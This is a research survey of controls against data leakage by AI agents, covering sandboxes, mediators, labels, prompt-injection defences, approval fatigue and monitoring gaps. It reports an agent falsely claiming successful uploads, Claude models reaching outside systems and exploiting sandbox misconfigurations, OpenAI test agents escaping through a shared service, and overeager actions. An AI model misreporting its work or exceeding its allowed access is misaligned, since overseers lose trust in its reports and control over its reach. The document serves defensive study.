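In a separate study of 72 runs, Singh and Srinivasa replaced the content check with a simple rule based on run history. Once the agent tried to open the secret file, the rule blocked all further web requests and shell commands. No harm occurred in six attack runs, but the agent completed only two of six ordinary tasks, compared with four of six with the mediator but without this rule. The sandbox alone matched the rule on both measures. The rule was as restrictive as a strict context label because it also blocked harmless public messages after one sensitive read.

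In the opposite approach, the mediator sent only messages that matched an approved text. The first version rejected both attacks and both legitimate uploads. The legitimate uploads had the right content but represented a line break differently from the approved text. A second version accepted several ways of writing the line break, delivered both legitimate uploads and still rejected both attacks.

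The researchers tested each version in only two attack runs and two ordinary runs, and they designed the second version after seeing the first fail. The approach also requires knowing the permitted message in advance. The clinic could use it for a ticket with a fixed set of choices, such as "payment failed" and an insurance type, but not for a free-text description. The clinic could replace the description with such a form, but the tickets would then explain less.

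In *Names Are Not Objects*, Commey (2026) tested a more thorough mediator. A sandboxed agent can reach files, programs and the network only through this mediator, which identifies the actual file or service behind each request before allowing or blocking it. Commey ran 74 scripted attacks and checked the results in files and service records instead of relying on the mediator's replies.

With a list of permitted tools, 66 attacks succeeded. Adding a sandbox for the agent's commands reduced the number to 56. With Commey's mediator and sandbox, two succeeded. Both sent a secret to an approved address in a form the content check didn't recognise. The mediator held another 14 attacks for human review.

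This result depended on the sandbox, which forces every request through the mediator. Without it, the agent could act directly instead of asking the mediator, and all ten attacks that did so succeeded. The two layers therefore protect far better together than either would alone. The protection also made the agent less useful, as it completed 43 of 46 single operations but only four of seven longer workflows. Commey designed both the system and the attacks, so an outside test might find more weaknesses.

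### A test with existing security tools

Singh and Srinivasa ran another 80 tests to find out whether the mediator would cause the same problem with more capable tools. They used SafeAgents, which scans tool calls and sends some to a model for judgement, and OpenShell, a sandbox. The mediator was their own, so the results don't reveal a flaw in either product.

| Configuration | Harmful attack runs, of those scored | Attack runs not scored | Ordinary tasks completed |
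|---|---|---|---|
| Neither restriction | 10 of 12 | 0 | 4 of 4 |
| SafeAgents | 4 of 8 | 4 | 4 of 4 |
| OpenShell | 0 of 12 | 0 | 2 of 4 |
| Both, without mediator | 0 of 9 | 3 | 2 of 4 |
| Both, with mediator | 2 of 7 | 5 | 4 of 4 |

The sandbox stopped the attacks that SafeAgents missed, but it also blocked legitimate uploads. The mediator allowed those uploads again but also leaked the secret in both runs of one attack. SafeAgents could have inspected the requests that leaked it, but its scanner found nothing suspicious, so it did not pass them to the judge.

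SafeAgents is hard to assess because in the 12 unscored runs the judge returned no usable verdict and the software blocked the call as a precaution. When the researchers replayed the judge's 18 inputs, the same 12 failed because the model reached its output limit before answering. With a higher limit, it returned a verdict to block for all 18. A control can therefore appear to judge calls correctly when it is blocking them because of an error. Counting the unscored runs as safe would have overstated the evidence for SafeAgents.

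### Which actions each control checks

A policy engine with a perfect rule can still miss a leak if the action never reaches the engine. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite weakness in controls in the operating system's kernel. These controls can track a program's access to files and networks but have no information about the agent's task.

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) presents a way to measure this coverage. It identifies 15 paths by which an agent's decision can have an effect, such as a call to a tool server over the network, and eight designs for placing controls, from no control to a control in the kernel.

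The method has two stages. The first examines a control's source code to predict which paths it can check. The second runs a fixed series of 15 actions and compares the control's records with those of a separate sensor in the kernel. No model takes part in this stage, so every control is tested on the same actions. Before the test, the software tries an action that the control must refuse, to make sure the control is working.

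Each action then gets one of three main results. It is "checked" if the control evaluated it, "bypassed" if it took effect without evaluation, and "prevented" if something else, such as a closed network, blocked it. Prevented actions don't count as successes for the control if it never received the request.

The table shows how many of the 15 paths each position can check, according to the researchers' analysis. It leaves out paths whose coverage depends on how an organisation connects the parts.

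| Position of the control | Paths checked |
|---|---|
| Gateway for tool servers reached over the web | 1 |
| Gateway that also handles local tool servers | 3 |
| The agent software's own permission system | 5 |
| Operating system's kernel | 13 |

Five of the paths are not checked by any design outside the kernel, so combining those designs doesn't help with them. Adding a gateway to the agent's own permission system showed some requests in more detail but checked no additional paths. Blocking the network did help, because it prevented two direct connections that the gateway couldn't check. This supports combining a policy engine with a sandbox, even though a sandbox doesn't examine the meaning of messages.

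The tests of real software covered only four of the 15 paths. Together, a gateway and the agent's permission system checked all seven tool calls but none of the other eight actions. The kernel control, ActPlane, checked seven of those eight actions but none of the tool calls.

Together, these controls would have checked 14 of the 15 actions if each had worked as it did separately. Toyoda and colleagues recommend combining controls at different levels but didn't test this combination. ActPlane's measured coverage was well below what a kernel control could achieve in theory, because it checks only the kinds of system activity its developers have added support for.

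ActPlane can also carry labels between files and programs, for example to stop data from a settings file reaching the network. Zheng and colleagues found that it slowed agents' work by 1.9% and a large software build by up to 8.4%. But ActPlane doesn't inspect file contents, so its labels can't show whether the clinic's ticket mentions the symptom.

Toyoda and colleagues measured whether a control checked an action, but not whether its decision was correct, so an action that counts as checked may still be a leak. The status-report upload, for example, would count as checked because the policy engine examined the destination and approved it.

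### When one defence interferes with another

In *DefenseComposer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied combinations on a much larger scale. They tested 66 configurations of 13 defences against prompt injection on AgentDojo, including an agent with no defence. Including follow-up tests, they collected 26,222 runs. The defences included methods that mark or clean untrusted text, restrict which tools the agent may use, or check its proposed actions, but not sandboxes.

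The results below are for Gemini 2.5 Flash with AgentDojo's standard attacks.

| Defences | Attack success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 80.0% |
| Markers around untrusted text, and fewer tools | 0.4% | 77.5% |
| Action check, and one text cleaner | 0.0% | 50.0% |
| Action check, two text cleaners, and markers within the text | 0.0% | 5.0% |

The four-defence combination adds two defences to the pair in the row above it. Adding them cut task completion from 50% to 5% and did not improve the attack result, which was already zero.

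Chen and colleagues examined the 38 ordinary tasks that the agent failed with all four defences in place. Thirty of the failures came from interactions between the defences, six matched a failure that one defence had already caused by itself, and two were unclear. In a related test, a defence added warning characters to everything from an untrusted source, including a file's ID number. The agent then passed the altered number to a file tool, which couldn't find the file.

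The researchers fixed one such problem in the four-defence combination by preserving information about where each cleaned piece of text belonged. Task completion rose from 5% to 35%, still with no successful attacks. Defences can also work better together than alone. With both defences in the second row of the table, the agent completed 75.0% of users' tasks under attack, compared with 48.3% and 52.9% with each alone.

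Sandboxes don't rewrite text, so they shouldn't cause this kind of failure, but systems that hide data in variables, such as FIDES, could. A content filter placed too early would receive the variable's name instead of the text it was supposed to inspect. The filter has to run after the software has replaced the variable with the text, immediately before the data leaves.

### Measuring what arrived

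A receiver's records are better evidence than a count of blocked calls, but researchers still have to recognise the secret in them. In the 72-run study, Singh and Srinivasa's original check missed three disclosures that they later found by decoding the messages. Two of these were in runs with only the policy engine, and counting them raised the number of harmful attack runs under that control from two to four out of six, halving its apparent effectiveness.

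A poor measure of useful work can also hide differences between controls. In that study, the agent completed two of six ordinary tasks in every configuration when judged by a strict formatting test. The scores were equal even though some configurations delivered messages that failed only because of a formatting detail and others blocked the messages altogether.

The agent's reports could not replace these records. When the mediator's first approved-text rule refused four uploads, the receiver got nothing, but the agent reported success all four times and didn't try again. Someone reading its reports would have believed that the legitimate uploads had worked and that the secret had leaked in the attack runs.

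*AgentCanary* (2026) likewise scores safety by whether harm occurred in the test environment, rather than by refusals or the agent's choice of tools. This matters because agents usually continue after a call is blocked. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) tracked what agents did after a guard called AttriGuard blocked them. In one set of tests, the guard blocked 13 unauthorised actions, and the agent still completed the authorised task in 12 of those runs. It also blocked nine authorised actions, and none of those runs recovered, a difference that a log of blocked calls would not show.

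## Gaps that arise because the controls must be operated

In most of the tests described so far, researchers switched on the controls, wrote the rules and made sure everything worked before the agent started. In a working organisation, somebody has to do this and keep doing it. Data can get past a well-designed control because an administrator left it off, a tired user approved an exception, or nobody acted on a warning.

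Designed-in protection follows from how a system is built, so it needs much less attention than operated protection, which lasts only as long as people configure, maintain and watch it. For example, if the clinic's agent runs in a virtual machine with no network card, its code can't contact an outside address until somebody changes the system. An allowlist, which is operated protection, can block the same connection, but only while the list is correct and the filter is enforcing it.

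The same contrast applies to message content. If a ticket form offers only fixed choices, an agent has nowhere to enter a patient's symptom, whereas a form with a free-text box needs a filter that detects the symptom every time.

### Switching the controls on

According to Microsoft, Copilot CLI checks labels from GitHub's MCP server only if a user makes two changes. The user must add a line to the server's configuration so that it sends labels, and turn on a feature flag (a switch for functions still under development) so that Copilot CLI checks them. If the user changes only the configuration, the server sends labels but nothing enforces them. Even with both changes, the checks covered only some of GitHub's tools in June 2026.

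Agent Framework includes a version of FIDES, which Microsoft describes as experimental and offers only to developers who work in Python. The developer has to add it to each agent, label the data sources, and set a limit on each tool that sends data, such as the highest confidentiality level allowed in a public comment. Further settings determine what happens when a call breaks a policy:

| Mode | Effect on a call that breaks a policy |
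|---|---|
| Hard block | The software stops the call and returns an error |
| Human approval | The software asks a person, who can let the call go ahead |
| Dry run | The call goes ahead |

Microsoft suggests the dry run for adding labels to an existing agent, so that developers can see how often the policies would interrupt work before they turn enforcement on. Like Audit mode in Foundry, the dry run provides no protection. The settings are also easy to misread. The blocking option is on by default, but the software ignores it once a developer turns on human approval. Someone who checks only the blocking option might not realize that a user can approve a call that breaks a policy.

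Microsoft says the experimental status leaves it free to improve the design, so the status isn't evidence that labels work badly. But the good test results for FIDES apply only to agents whose developers have added it and configured it well. Claude Code's sandbox has the same limit, because it is off until somebody turns it on.

### Approving exceptions

Claude Code users approved about 93% of its permission requests, and Anthropic noticed within weeks of the launch that users were giving the requests less attention.

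The 93% approval rate isn't an error rate, since most of the requests may have been harmless. Anthropic doesn't report how often users approved requests that would have leaked data. If they approved those at the same rate, they would block an average of only 0.7 of every ten leaks that a policy engine referred to them (10 × 0.07). A rule that requires user approval may therefore protect much less than one that blocks the request outright.

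Anthropic found that experienced users let an agent's actions go ahead automatically about twice as often as new users did, but also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to watch the run as a whole and step in when it goes wrong. This can work well for a programming mistake, which the user can correct afterwards, but less well for a leak, because a single request can send the data before anyone interrupts.

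People also need enough information to judge a request. When a call breaks a policy in Agent Framework, the user sees the tool's name and the label that caused the violation. Microsoft calls these approvals coarse and plans to explain them better. A receptionist told that the context is "private" still doesn't know which fact in the ticket the IT desk shouldn't see. Microsoft's sample policy for Teams is more helpful because it identifies the people who would gain access.

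Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code hands many of these decisions to a second model. It blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of "overeager" actions, in which the agent does more than the user wanted. The 17% figure covers overeager behaviour in general, so the miss rate for leaks could be higher or lower. Using a model avoids approval fatigue, but this one misses too much to be the only protection. Anthropic recommends using auto mode inside a sandbox.

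Anthropic concluded that administrators should set an always-on boundary for Claude Cowork, whose users often can't read a shell command. This removes a decision that users are poorly equipped to make. The administrator still has to choose the boundary, but only once and with time to think, whereas users would have to decide many times a day in the middle of other work.

### Maintaining custom parts

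Anthropic's engineers expected their own software to be the weakest part of their sandboxes, because well-resourced attackers had been testing gVisor and similar components for years before agents existed. Anthropic therefore concentrated its reviews on the newer parts it had built around those components, but one of them still failed, the custom proxy that checked Cowork's outbound traffic.

These cases suggest using standard components wherever possible, but some checks need custom work. A standard proxy can check a site's name, but someone has to add the rule that uploads should go only to the user's own account. Anthropic fixed the Cowork leak by writing another custom proxy, which its engineers now also have to maintain. The evidence for preferring standard components comes mainly from one company's experience with three products, and standard components can have serious flaws too.

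Some maintenance is necessary because other people's software changes. A company can inspect a tool on its own computers and keep using that version, but the operator of a remote tool can change the tool at any time, so an earlier approval may no longer be justified. Anthropic continually reviews the tools in its directory and advises treating all others as untrusted and testing them with made-up data first.

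People can misconfigure a sandbox even when its software works. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes Anthropic's search through recent internal tests of unreleased models. In the tests that used the company's sandbox software, Anthropic found no case in which a model broke through the boundary to reach outside resources. It did find that people had made various mistakes in setting up the sandboxes and that models had made use of these mistakes, though none of these cases compromised a system outside the sandbox.

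### Seeing inside the sandbox

Many companies run endpoint detection and response software, which monitors the programs on their computers for signs of an attack and alerts the security team. When companies evaluated Cowork, their security teams asked why this software couldn't detect what the agent was doing. The virtual machine that confined the agent also kept the monitoring software out. From the host computer, all the activity inside looked like a single program.

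Anthropic responded by letting administrators export event logs. The logs help investigators work out what happened, but Anthropic acknowledges that reading them later does not replace live monitoring. A company that must show regulators or customers that it monitors every computer may have to choose between the stronger sandbox and its usual oversight.

A process sandbox is easier to monitor than a virtual machine because its programs run on the host's kernel, but it isolates them less strongly. A company can avoid part of this trade-off by placing sensors inside the virtual machine, but an agent that took control of the machine might be able to interfere with them.

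Better logs wouldn't reveal a leak like the Cowork upload, so Anthropic prefers to inspect tool results before the agent's model reads them. A small, fast model can do this, but the inspection slows the agent down and still misses some attacks.

Someone also has to interpret the alerts. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out through a shared internal service. An alert had come weeks earlier, but staff had judged that it was no reason to stop the test (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*; OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026).

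OpenAI has since made part of its response automatic. According to Fortune (2026), its new monitoring pauses a model's activity if staff can't resolve an alert within 30 minutes. Anthropic's equivalent acts sooner. When it detects an attempt to escape a test environment, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. In both systems, work stops if nobody responds. False alarms therefore stop useful work too, and people still have to choose what triggers an alarm.

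Investigating an incident can create new risks. After the phishing exercise in which Claude Code sent out an employee's credentials, Anthropic's staff shared the successful prompt on Slack to discuss it. Somebody pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack, so Anthropic added a distinctive string to the conversation that would let it notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### A record that the control was active

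An organisation that says its sandbox prevented a leak needs to know that the sandbox was working at the time. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, argue that every control needs its own evidence. A reviewer should be able to tell from a control's configuration and activation record which boundary it defended during the run. A product description or a successful test from last year doesn't show this.

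They propose grading each kind of evidence a claim needs as absent, weak, moderate or strong. The claim can be no stronger than the lowest grade:

strength of claim = min(*e*₁, *e*₂, …, *e*ₙ)

Here each *e* is the grade for one necessary kind of evidence. If reviewers can't determine a grade, they count that evidence as absent.

In one of their examples, a developer tests a tool-using agent on simulated websites and services, records every run in full, and then claims that the agent is safe to use with real accounts. The records may be strong evidence of what happened in the tests, but the safety claim is unsupported if the developer has no evidence that permission checks would contain the agent on a real account. A narrower claim, that the agent can complete the tasks with the simulated tools, could still be justified.

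Suppose the clinic's staff want to claim that the egress filter confined yesterday's run. They have a strong record of the agent's tool calls and a moderate record of the filter's rules, but no record of whether the filter was in Audit or Enforced mode. Evidence of the mode is therefore graded "absent", and because the rule uses the lowest grade, the claim fails. A reliable log entry showing the mode would help, but more attack tests would not.

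Singh and colleagues also warn that someone who can alter the records can make a test look stronger than it was, so the clinic should keep the records where the agent can't change them. If a component fails, two controls that rely on it may fail together, and two records that come from it may both be wrong.

The rule limits what can be claimed, but even strong grades throughout don't prove that a system is safe. A record that a filter was active doesn't show that its decisions were correct. Singh and colleagues present worked examples instead of new experiments, and two reviewers might grade the same evidence differently.

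Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows what can go wrong without such a record. Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems four times during security tests. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the tests connected.

Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of runs that it believed might have had internet access, and found three of the four incidents. The search missed a group of connected runs that included the fourth. Anthropic discovered this group in August while preparing transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, of which software flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. A reliable record of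 which runs had internet access would probably have made much of this work unnecessary.

In October 2026, Anthropic suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations (Southern, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026). A removed connection needs less supervision than a filtered one, but the earlier mistake shows that someone still has to check that it is gone.

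### The case for building protection in

Controls that people must operate can fail because people forget, misjudge or misconfigure things. Developers could try to remove the opportunities for leaks before anyone uses the agent, as *Data Leakage Prevention in Agentic Applications via Preemptive Hardening* (Shukla, Bellov and colleagues, 2026) argues. The paper attributes most serious failures to familiar engineering faults, such as tools with too much access, missing allowlists and exposed credentials. Controls that act during a run may limit the damage, but they leave the faults in the code.

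Their system repairs an application in three stages. It starts by reading the source code to find the agents, their tools and prompts, the memory they use and the messages they exchange. A language model then marks where sensitive data enters and traces the routes by which it could leave. Each step in a route has a label made of zeros and ones, with one digit for each category of sensitive data. The label combines the step's own sensitivity with that of everything that feeds into it:

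label(step) = own label OR label(source 1) OR … OR label(source *n*)

Suppose each label has three digits, which stand for personal data, credentials and internal instructions, in that order. A patient's record has the label (1, 0, 0) and a settings file has (0, 1, 0). A ticket that could draw on both has (1, 1, 0). These labels describe what the code might do in any run, whereas a context label records what an agent has read.

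In the second stage, the system changes the code along the riskiest routes. It can remove tools an agent doesn't need, restrict where a tool may send data, and pass the next agent only the facts it needs. It also rewrites prompts to present outside text as data instead of instructions.

The last stage tests the repaired application with ordinary requests and with attacks written by a language model. The attacking model receives the route to target and a record of which earlier attempts worked. Successful attacks and broken tasks go back to the second stage, for up to ten rounds. Each round also repeats the attacks that worked before.

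Shukla and colleagues tried this on five applications. The most successful attacks pressured the agent with urgency or safety fears. The table shows how often those attacks succeeded, along with the share of ordinary tasks each application completed after hardening or with a modified version of FIDES. All five applications completed every ordinary task before these changes.

| Application | Pressure attacks, before | Pressure attacks, hardened | Ordinary tasks, hardened | Ordinary tasks, modified FIDES |
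|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email responder | 34.7% | 0.0% | 100% | 0% |
| HR assistant | 51.0% | 0.0% | 76.9% | 38.5% |
| Candidate hiring | 26.7% | 0.0% | 97.1% | 0% |
| Network monitor | 58.4% | 7.4% | 100% | 90% |
| Trip planner | 44.7% | 0.0% | 100% | 80% |

Hardening also stopped all the attacks that tried to override instructions, which had succeeded 11.4% to 22.2% of the time. Plain requests for private data never worked, even before hardening.

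These results are promising, but they probably overstate how well the method works. The system repaired each application until it resisted four categories of attack, and the reported rates cover the same four categories. Shukla and colleagues also built three of the applications themselves. They calculated their headline figure, a 91% reduction for the network monitor, by adding up the success rates for different kinds of attack. For pressure attacks alone, the success rate fell from 58.4% to 7.4%, a reduction of 87%. They also give the hardened network monitor's task completion as 91.0% in one place and 100% in another.

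The hardened agent looked less secure in a test on AgentDojo, where it resisted only 74.1% of attacks, whereas no attack broke FIDES's rules in the tests by Costa and colleagues. Under attack, the hardened agent completed 72.2% of users' tasks, compared with 37.0% for an agent with one of the benchmark's built-in defences. But in the Slack setting, it resisted 80% of attacks, while the agent with the built-in defence resisted all of them. The overall averages suggest that the comparison used about 54 of the benchmark's 629 cases. If so, small differences mean little.

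### How fair the comparison with FIDES is

FIDES looks almost unusable in the five applications. With the modified FIDES, they completed fewer tasks and gave unsupported answers in 76.9% to 100% of cases, compared with 0% to 23.1% after hardening. Shukla and colleagues conclude that a defence can block leaks and still fail in practice, because it replaces unsafe actions with unfinished tasks and invented answers.

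The comparison measures usefulness and gives no leakage rates for FIDES, so it is a fair warning about strict rules but doesn't show which method protects data better. How much an agent can do under FIDES also depends heavily on its labels and policies. An email responder has to act on messages from strangers, so a policy that accepts only trusted input could block every reply. With GPT-4o and policies written for AgentDojo, FIDES completed about half of the tasks.

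The trip planner with FIDES completed 80% of its tasks, but all its outputs contained unsupported material. Completion evidently didn't require an accurate answer, so the completion figures may overstate how useful some of these applications were.

### Why the difference is one of degree

Protection built into an application still requires human work. For each application they harden, Shukla and colleagues need a component that runs it and another that defines what counts as a leak. If developers add a tool or change a prompt, they have to repeat the process, because the earlier tests covered different code. Some of the repairs are checks that run before each tool call, so they resemble the runtime controls that the method is supposed to make less necessary. Others are rewritten prompts, which work only if the model follows them.

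Other designs leave people with different work:

| Protection | What its construction ensures | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Key held outside the sandbox | Code inside can't read the key | Limit what the key permits |
| Virtual machine with selected folders | Code inside can't open other folders | Choose the folders |
| FIDES | Labels follow the data, and the model can't skip the check | Label the sources and write the policies |
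| CaMeL | Tool results can't add steps to the plan | Write a policy for each tool |
| Hardened application | The agent no longer has the tools the repair removed | Repeat the process when the code changes |

Protections built into a system's design can also change. When Anthropic moved Cowork's agent loop and local MCP servers out of the virtual machine, it changed protection that users couldn't have switched off themselves.

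Shukla and colleagues accept much of this. They present hardening as an addition to runtime controls, and they note that applications with several users need stronger checks on who may see whose data. People who operate a system like FIDES could also use their analysis to draft labels and policies.

Designs differ most in how many human decisions they require and what happens when one is wrong. If the clinic forgets to put the insurer's website on the allowlist, the agent can't do its job, and someone will notice that day. If a developer forgets to label the patient-record tool in Agent Framework and keeps the default settings, the agent carries on with no sign of trouble. With a default of "private", the ticket that leaks the data would instead be blocked or require approval.
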